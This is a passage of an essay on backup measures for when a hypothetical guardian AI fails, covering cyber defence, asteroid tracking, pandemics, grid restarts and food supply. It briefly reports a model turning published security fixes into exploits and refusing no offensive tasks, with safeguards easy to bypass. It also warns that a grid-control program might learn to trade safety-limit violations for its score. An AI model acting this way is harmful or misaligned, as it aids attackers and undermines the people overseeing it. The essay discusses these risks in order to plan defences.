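Small models look surprisingly strong in some tests because the testers have already done part of the search. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with examples of old software flaws it had found. The security company AISLE then tested small, cheap models on some of the same flaws. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code for them. Suppose a model instead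 has to check a whole program of 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and it wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Even if it never misses the real flaw, somebody has to pick that flaw out of about 500 false alarms.

A fairer test gives the models a whole program. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, did this with Fider, a small web application whose maintainers had recently repaired 15 flaws. They ran eight models in the same surrounding software, without internet access, and counted how many of the 15 each one found. The maintainers had published the repairs after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered them. The open-weight models found only slightly fewer flaws than the best closed ones. The authors work for Hacktron, which sells this kind of testing. AI-based products from two other companies originally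 found the 15 flaws, so the test leaves out any that were too subtle for those products.

Weaker models have done well on live systems too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The software and expertise around a model evidently matter a lot, which is encouraging for a fallback layer because its builders can improve both without making the model more powerful.

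A repair has to reach every user, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working exploits for six releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and would have needed only one click from a victim. To close the gap between publishing and delivery, defenders have to deliver repairs faster or keep them secret until they can. A stronger defensive model would not close it. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours, not days. During a guardian's outage, that could depend more on staff and rehearsed procedures than on how capable the tools are.

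### Defences that do not require matching the attacker

Some protections work even if nobody anticipates the attack. The most rigorous is verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. If a proof shows that one program cannot read another's memory, even a superintelligent attacker will find no flaw that allows this, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In a DARPA project in the 2010s, engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around seL4, a verified operating-system core. Professional hackers who started with access to the camera software could not reach the flight controls.

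Verified programs are also the best candidates for a simple backup that may be perfect. But seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, while ordinary operating systems have tens of millions, so for now proofs can protect only a small core of a system. They also don't protect against stolen passwords or faulty chips. Before it fails, a guardian could write verified versions of important software. Writing a proof is hard, but a small program can check one mechanically, so people could check the guardian's proofs with their own program instead of trusting the guardian. They would still have to make sure that the specification described what they wanted. The software would keep working during any later outage of the guardian.

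Isolation is less rigorous but much cheaper. An attacker on the internet cannot reach a disconnected computer, however capable the attacker's model is, unless somebody carries malware in or connects the machine by mistake. Such mistakes are common. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models contact internal services that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach. Weaker tools are well suited to checking such settings, because a network has a limited number of connections and defenders can test each one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advises organisations to disconnect everything that does not need internet access and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, repair or monitor them. He also advises them to make sure they can cut off compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies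 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Offline backups limit the damage when isolation fails, because an attacker who encrypts or deletes everything on a network cannot reach a copy that is disconnected from it. Staff still have to find out how the attacker got in before they restore the data, or the attacker may get in the same way again. Weaker tools can help with that investigation, as GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face.

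Operators can also keep machinery running by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers manually and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. SANS, which trains security specialists, describes Locked Shields, a 2026 exercise in Estonia in which more than 4,000 experts from 41 countries defended simulated national infrastructure, with real industrial equipment, during attacks. Exercises like this could help engineers keep their manual skills under a guardian.

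These measures protect best against destruction and disruption. They are much less useful against theft, because restoring a backup does not retrieve a stolen weapon design. Dangerous information therefore has to be on isolated machines before an outage begins.

### The dispute over open defensive models

Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines because Z.ai had made the model free to download, but an attacker could have downloaded it just as easily. Two weeks after the intrusion, on 27 July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA and other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models and tools for defence. NVIDIA cited the Hugging Face case and argued that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are held back when speed matters most. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* adds that safety depends on the whole system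 around a model, including its permissions, logs and tests, and that open tools let more defenders examine these. The Linux Foundation, a founding member, writes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that it also hopes to give defenders more visibility and control.

Members of the alliance and others, including OpenAI, signed an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. According to Help Net Security's summary, he agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. But he rejected the claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attackers have a strong natural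 advantage. He wanted rigorous testing before each release to determine whether a model raises the risk. Both sides have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells the chips used to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The evidence on misuse supports Amodei's worry. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Irregular later tested the model on offensive tasks and found that it refused none of them, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass.

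The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the same model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a gang using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is strongest for defences that a few experts can build once and send to everyone, such as a fix for a widely used program. It is weaker where each organisation has to do the work itself, since many hospitals lack the staff.

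Uren (2026) considers the debate over restricting Mythos moot because freely available models have closed the gap with the best closed ones. The Kimi K3 results from the following month suggest that a small gap remained. Restricting a model may still give defenders a few extra months, which is useful if they spend them repairing the vulnerabilities the model finds, but it does not protect them permanently.

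A fallback layer does not depend on which side of this argument is right, because its operators need a model's weights but do not need everyone else to have them. A government could obtain a closed model from its developer, remove the filters that block investigations, and keep it on guarded machines. The operators would have what Hugging Face had, without giving attackers the same help. But fewer outsiders would inspect the model, and thieves would have a strong reason to steal it.

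A few guarded copies might also not be enough. If a guardian had protected every network in the world, its outage would leave thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies needing help on the same day, and a central team could not serve them all. As a reasonable compromise, the team could keep the strongest tools and developers could publish weaker ones that testing has shown to add little to what attackers already have. Local staff would still have to install the weaker tools and practise with them before the outage.

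## Pandemics, asteroids and loss of infrastructure

Vaccines, spacecraft and large power transformers take months or years to make, while a repaired program can reach computers all over the world within hours. A guardian with its own factories and robots might shorten those production times. People using weaker AI tools would have to work at the pace of ordinary factories, laboratories and launch sites.

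### Tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroids are the clearest example of a fixed threat, and people already watch for them with software that is simple compared with modern AI. A telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times, one program finds points of light that have moved, and another fits an orbit to each point's positions. Because the measurements are never exact, many slightly different orbits fit them. Monitoring programs search that range for orbits that hit the Earth and calculate the probability of an impact.

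*Completeness of Impact Monitoring* (2018) describes two independent systems that monitor asteroids for possible impacts: CLOMON-2, at the University of Pisa since 1999, and Sentry, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory since 2002. *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* (2020) reports that Sentry updates its predictions daily. In *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021), the developers of a new version ran it on every known near-Earth asteroid. It listed 1,214 with some chance of impact, compared with 1,134 for the old version. The two versions gave very similar results except for impacts less likely than about one in ten million, so the old version was missing very little that mattered.

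These systems had their most serious test in twenty years with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across and could have devastated a city. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that software listed the object for other observers and gave it its official name within about 12 hours, without human involvement. Sentry, the Italian system NEODyS and the European Space Agency's Aegis each calculated roughly a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Their figures differed by less than 20%, and staff at the three centres checked them before publishing.

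The chance then rose for weeks. It passed 1% in late January and peaked on 18 February 2025, when NASA put it at 3.1% and the other two centres at 2.8% and 2.3%. Two days later it was back below 1%. In its final notice on 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) put it at 0.004%.

A rise of this kind can happen without any new danger, and the asteroid's later chance of hitting the Moon shows why. As the asteroid passes in 2032, its position along one axis decides whether it hits. If the uncertainty in that position follows a bell curve, the probability of a hit is roughly

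P ≈ (w / σ) × φ(d / σ)

where w is the width of the strip of positions that lead to a hit, d is the distance from the best estimate to the middle of that strip, σ is the standard deviation, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With the observations made up to May 2025, w was about 2,630 km, d about 9,800 km and σ 23,000 km. That gives 4.2%, which agrees with the published figure of about 4%. If astronomers had halved σ without moving the best estimate, the chance would have risen to 6.3%. Better measurements make a hit look more likely for as long as the target stays well inside the range of possible positions.

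The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new observations cut σ to 720 km and put the best estimate 28σ from the nearest position that would lead to a hit on the Moon. They also ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next hundred years.

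A high-school student could check this arithmetic, but the measurements were much harder to get because the asteroid was moving away and fading. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how it became too faint for small telescopes, then for telescopes of about two metres. A bright moon stopped all observations for about a week in February, and after that only some of the largest telescopes on Earth could detect it. By March 2025 it was too faint for those as well, and they could not have detected it again until 2028. That would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for earlier images of the asteroid.

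New surveys will make telescope time even scarcer. Borzych expects two of them to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. Specialised AI could help decide which of these objects most need a second look, and could search old images for faint streaks that people missed. In 2004, astronomers called off an alarm about the larger asteroid Apophis within days, after finding it in images taken three months before its discovery.

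The three monitoring centres are also a working example of a fallback layer. During the campaign, wildfires forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to shut down its server, but the other two centres are in Italy, out of the fires' reach. All three use the same telescope measurements, so one bad measurement could cause errors at all of them. The centres therefore agreed to check one another's data while keeping their own calculation methods. If a guardian ever took over this work, keeping the three centres running alongside it would cost very little.

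### Pushing an asteroid off course

In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The spacecraft steered itself for its last hours using conventional image-processing software. Its momentum alone would have shortened each orbit by about 7 minutes, but *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. The impact threw rock back in the direction the spacecraft had come from, and the recoil added to the push on the asteroid.

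The formula for such a push is

ΔV = β × m × v / M

where m and v are the spacecraft's mass and speed, M is the asteroid's mass, and β is the factor by which the flying rock multiplies the push. For Dimorphos, *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts β between 2.2 and 4.9. The range is wide because it depends on the asteroid's density, which DART did not measure.

The push needed also depends strongly on timing, because a small change in speed moves the asteroid further from its old path with every month that passes. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) calculates the change in speed needed to move 2024 YR4 clear of the Moon in the worst case. In November 2028, 0.22 centimetres a second would be enough. Fifty days before the collision, it would take 310 centimetres a second, about 1,400 times as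 much.

Too strong a push could also break an asteroid into large pieces on unpredictable paths. To avoid this, Barbee and colleagues limit the change in the asteroid's speed to a tenth of its escape velocity, the speed at which a loose rock would leave its surface for good. For their middle estimate of 2024 YR4, that limit is about 0.34 centimetres a second. A 500-kilogram spacecraft arriving at 6 kilometres a second, roughly DART's size and speed, would exceed it tenfold if β were 3. A lighter spacecraft might work, but the asteroid's plausible masses range from about 51,000 to 711,000 tonnes, so nobody could choose the right size without visiting it first. The best launch dates for such a visit were in late 2028, when the time for the gentlest push would have passed or nearly passed.

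Barbee and colleagues therefore judged deflection impractical. They preferred to break the asteroid into fragments of 10 metres or less, either with a heavy spacecraft launched between April 2030 and April 2032 or with a nuclear explosion. Hibberd and Eubanks (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, had found that a spacecraft of only tens to hundreds of kilograms could move the asteroid 1,000 km if launched in late 2027 or during most of 2028. Their formula has no term for the asteroid breaking up, which I think explains much of the disagreement. A guardian could do either calculation faster, but it too would need to know the asteroid's mass.

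Responding to an asteroid threat requires, above all, a spacecraft. In material for a 2024 exercise, NASA noted that developing a scouting mission has historically taken about three years, and that the earliest launches would require a spacecraft that was already built. In a 2021 exercise with a much shorter warning, NASA said it could not have launched anything in time. ESA's *Fast Development of Kinetic Impactor for Short Warning Asteroid Deflection* considers a case that requires a launch within about six months, which leaves only two or three months to build or adapt the spacecraft. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no spacecraft like DART was ready, although China planned a test of its own for 2027.

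As a backup against asteroids, two or three finished spacecraft in storage would be more useful than a better AI model. A guardian outage of a few months would seldom matter if astronomers had found the asteroid decades ahead. If they found it only weeks ahead, the tools could not stop it, the guardian probably couldn't either, and people could only evacuate the impact area.

### Detecting an outbreak

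Doctors discover most outbreaks by noticing unusual patients and ordering tests. The usual tests detect particular known germs, so a new one can spread for weeks before anyone identifies it. In metagenomic surveillance, a laboratory instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's sewage or swabs from air travellers, and compares them with genetic databases. This can reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for, including one that spreads before it makes people ill.

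Ordinary software already does most of the comparing. AI models trained on genetic sequences can help with fragments that match nothing in the databases, and a laboratory can run many of these models on its own computers. But the amount of sequencing limits how early anyone can detect a new virus, because no program can find a virus that left no trace in the fragments sequenced. Suppose a laboratory reads 100 million fragments a day, and one fragment in 50 million comes from the virus once one resident in a thousand has caught it. The laboratory will then see two viral fragments a day. If it read ten times as many fragments, it would see two a day when only one resident in 10,000 had caught the virus, which is about 17 days earlier if infections double every five days.

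A guardian would presumably pay for sequencing everywhere. The sequencing machines and the staff who collect samples could keep working during an outage if they did not depend on the guardian's network. Today's systems are far from that level. In *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the independent International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that outbreaks in 2025 exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access to treatment.

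### Designing a vaccine and making one

AI is already useful for designing vaccines. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN help researchers design new proteins. Their developers have released all three, so a university can run them on its own machines. In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built around a protein particle that University of Washington researchers had designed by computer.

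The design is only a small part of the work, though, as the history of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows. The day counts below start from 11 January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Day | Step | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Researchers finish the design | Computing, and years of earlier research |
| 27 | The company completes the first batch for trials | Manufacture |
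| 65 | The first volunteer receives a dose | Quality tests and permission |
| 198 | The large trial begins | Results from smaller trials |
| 342 | US regulators authorise emergency use | Recruiting volunteers and waiting for enough of them to fall ill |

The design took less than 1% of the time. If a superintelligence had produced it instantly and everything else had stayed the same, the vaccine would have arrived two days sooner.

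This is a favorable example, because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape. Design could take much longer for an unfamiliar virus. If design took a guardian one day and the tools 60, the delay would lengthen a response like Moderna's by only about 17%, but it would lengthen a response that otherwise took about 100 days by about 60%.

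The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks an international effort by governments and companies to provide tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. According to Health Policy Watch, the report concludes that the target is out of reach in many areas because of falling investment, pressure on research and dependence on a few funders, none of which a better design model would fix.

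Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. If nothing slows the spread and infections double every five days, they grow about a million-fold in that time. If masks, filtered air and fewer contacts stretch the doubling time to 20 days, they grow only 32-fold. A stockpile of good masks could therefore save more lives than a faster vaccine design, and it would work whether or not the guardian did. Once a vaccine exists, factories making a billion doses a month would still need 16 months to produce two doses for each of eight billion people.

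### 153 novices in a laboratory

An AI model can write instructions for laboratory work, but somebody still has to carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such instructions help beginners. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

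Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with the easier parts. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for that task, but they often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

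So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants already had a laboratory and supplies, so the trial did not measure how hard it would be to obtain those. Today's models are also considerably stronger than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

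Professionals would staff a fallback layer, and they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions than novices can, so the trial does not show how much the tools would help them. It does suggest that planners could not make up for a shortage of trained laboratory workers by giving volunteers AI models when an emergency began.

### When somebody designed the outbreak

A natural virus sometimes mutates enough to escape a vaccine, but it does so by chance rather than by design. The outbreak usually begins in one place, and the virus often has known relatives whose vaccines give researchers a starting point. An attacker could begin in several cities at once, choose an agent that existing tests and vaccines do not cover, and have another one ready. A deliberate outbreak is therefore an adaptive threat, and the countermeasures designed with the weaker AI may not keep up with the attacker's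 designs.

The best defences against such an attack do not depend on winning that contest. Masks, ultraviolet lamps and air filters stop many airborne germs, no matter who or what designed the germs. Metagenomic surveillance can detect a pathogen without anyone having to guess in advance which one the attacker will choose, and software can sometimes recognise tampering, for example where a sequence joins material from unrelated organisms. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their orders and customers. Weaker AI tools can help with all of this, but only where people have already installed the equipment and written the rules.

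### Restarting an electricity grid

If the guardian ran the electricity grid, its failure could cause a blackout. A grid that has lost all its power is hard to restart, because most power stations need electricity to begin generating. Engineers start with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use them to supply the others, a procedure known as a black start. They then reconnect customers in small steps, keeping supply closely matched to demand at each step so that the restored part of the grid doesn't fail again.

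On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their mainland electricity shortly after noon. The operators restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning. They didn't need advanced AI for this, but they relied on neighbouring countries that still had power. If a guardian ran the grids of a whole continent and they all failed together, that help would not be available.

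Researchers are now trying to automate parts of the process with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) works with a local network that has at most 2,400 kilowatts to share out, enough for perhaps 2,000 homes. The program's score at each step is

reward = a × (newly restored power) − b × (share of power lost) − c × (violations of limits)

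where important customers count for more in the first term, and a, b and c set how much each term matters. Since exceeding a safety limit only lowers the score, a program might learn to accept a small violation in return for restoring a hospital sooner. A simple separate check that blocks unsafe commands, in the manner of the Simplex architecture, would therefore be a sensible addition.

*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) points out that developers train these programs for particular conditions, and usually have to retrain them when the layout of the grid, the supply of renewable power or the demand changes. A disaster is likely to change all three, so this is a weakness in a backup. The paper proposes meta-learning, which trains a program on many different situations so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy*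 (2025) notes that accurate models of a real network are hard to obtain, and discusses methods that learn without them.

These programs cannot generate power, however good they become. After a disaster, a local network may have to rely on a few batteries, generators and solar panels. Replacing a damaged large transformer can take two years or more, because few factories make them and each order is largely custom work. Spare transformers would therefore help a badly damaged grid more than any restoration software.

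### Power and chips for the tools themselves

A blackout would also threaten the tools. A server with eight modern AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts when busy. A diesel generator burns about 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, so running one server continuously takes about 72 litres a day, or about 6,500 litres for three months, plus fuel for cooling. That is affordable for a few dozen servers on a guarded site, but would be much harder to arrange for thousands of hospitals and water companies, which would need the same fuel for their own equipment.

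Chips are the longer-term problem. Only a handful of factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on steady electricity and suppliers in many countries. After a collapse of infrastructure, the operators might have only the chips they had already stored. If 5% of these failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 60% would still work after ten years. The operators should plan to give up the largest models first, because many useful programs need far less computing power. An orbit-fitting program or a trained grid controller could run on a laptop, and a printed manual for a black start (restarting the grid without outside power) needs no electricity.

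### Food after a loss of sunlight

Soot from a nuclear war, or dust from a very large volcanic eruption or asteroid impact, could dim the sun for years. ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after such disasters, expects the calories from the world's crops to fall by about 80% to 90% in a full-scale nuclear winter.

Rationing and new food sources could make the remaining food last longer. If the world had stored enough to feed everyone normally for four months and crops fell to 15% of normal, eating as usual would empty the stores in 4.7 months. Rations at 75% of normal would extend that to 6.7 months, and if new sources also supplied 30% of normal needs, the stores would last 13 months. Grilo, Jaeck and colleagues (2024) study choices like these with linear optimisation, a standard method for finding the best plan under many limits. They compare a world that keeps trading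 food with one that doesn't, and consider rationing, cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses, seaweed, sugar from wood and protein from methane-eating bacteria.

Ordinary software can easily do this, and a language model could help officials adapt the plan to their own region. The main difficulties are building the factories and seaweed farms before the stores run out, and keeping countries willing to trade. People also need enough vitamins and minerals. Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, found that diets in poorer regions could lack calcium, iodine and vitamin B12, and they propose fortified food and cheap sources such as seaweed.

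Plans like these can fail if the facts behind them are wrong. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew staple crops in chambers that imitated the weather of a nuclear winter. Wheat, canola and potatoes produced usable harvests in tropical conditions, but in temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The crop models behind current assessments of food security leave this problem out. An AI that had learned from those models would probably repeat the mistake, and so might a guardian. A fairly cheap experiment revealed the problem, and people could run many more now. David Denkenberger is an author of all three studies, so it would also help if more groups did this research.

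### Technologies that lose their guard

The hardest case is a dangerous technology that people had allowed only because the guardian watched over it. If the guardian failed, every site using the technology would lose its protection on the same day. If there were 10,000 such sites and 100 teams could each secure two a day, securing them all would take 50 days. The weaker AI tools could read the sites' sensors and rank the sites by danger, but they could not physically secure them.

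A simple precaution for some machines would be to send the regular signal that shows the guardian is running to each site as well, and have the site shut itself down when the signal stopped. No AI would then have to notice the outage. However, an enemy who jammed the signal could shut down every site at once, so this suits only technologies that society can do without for a while. It also fails if the guardian keeps sending the signal after its judgement has gone wrong.

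The following table lists the main threats. I assume that the guardian has stopped and that the tools have their own power and computers. The last column rates my confidence in each judgement, which can be high even where the tools can do little.

| Threat | What the tools add | Limiting resource | Time available | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid found years ahead | Orbit checks, searches of old images, mission plans | Telescope time and ready spacecraft | Years to decades | High: people have done both steps without advanced AI |
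| Asteroid found weeks ahead | A forecast of where it will fall | Transport and shelter | Days to weeks | High: no spacecraft could launch in time |
| Natural pandemic | Earlier detection, vaccine designs | Sequencing, trials and factories | Weeks to contain it, months for a vaccine | Fairly high: the COVID-19 timeline is well known |
| Engineered pandemic | Detection of unknown agents, checks on DNA orders | Masks, clean air and trained staff | Days to weeks, and perhaps repeated attacks | Low: it depends on the attacker's skill |
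| Cyberattack | Finding and repairing flaws, investigation | Staff who can install repairs | Minutes to days | Medium: evidence exists, but only for small gaps in ability |
| Regional blackout | Plans for reconnecting customers | Stations that can start alone, spare transformers | Hours to days before serious harm | Medium: people can do it, but the AI methods are still research |
| Loss of sunlight | Plans for rationing, crops and trade | Stored food, factories and cooperation | Months | Medium: the arithmetic is simple, but the crop data are thin |
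| Technology that only the guardian kept safe | Lists of sites and warnings from sensors | Inspectors and automatic shutdown | Possibly none | Low on the details, but high that the tools alone are not enough |
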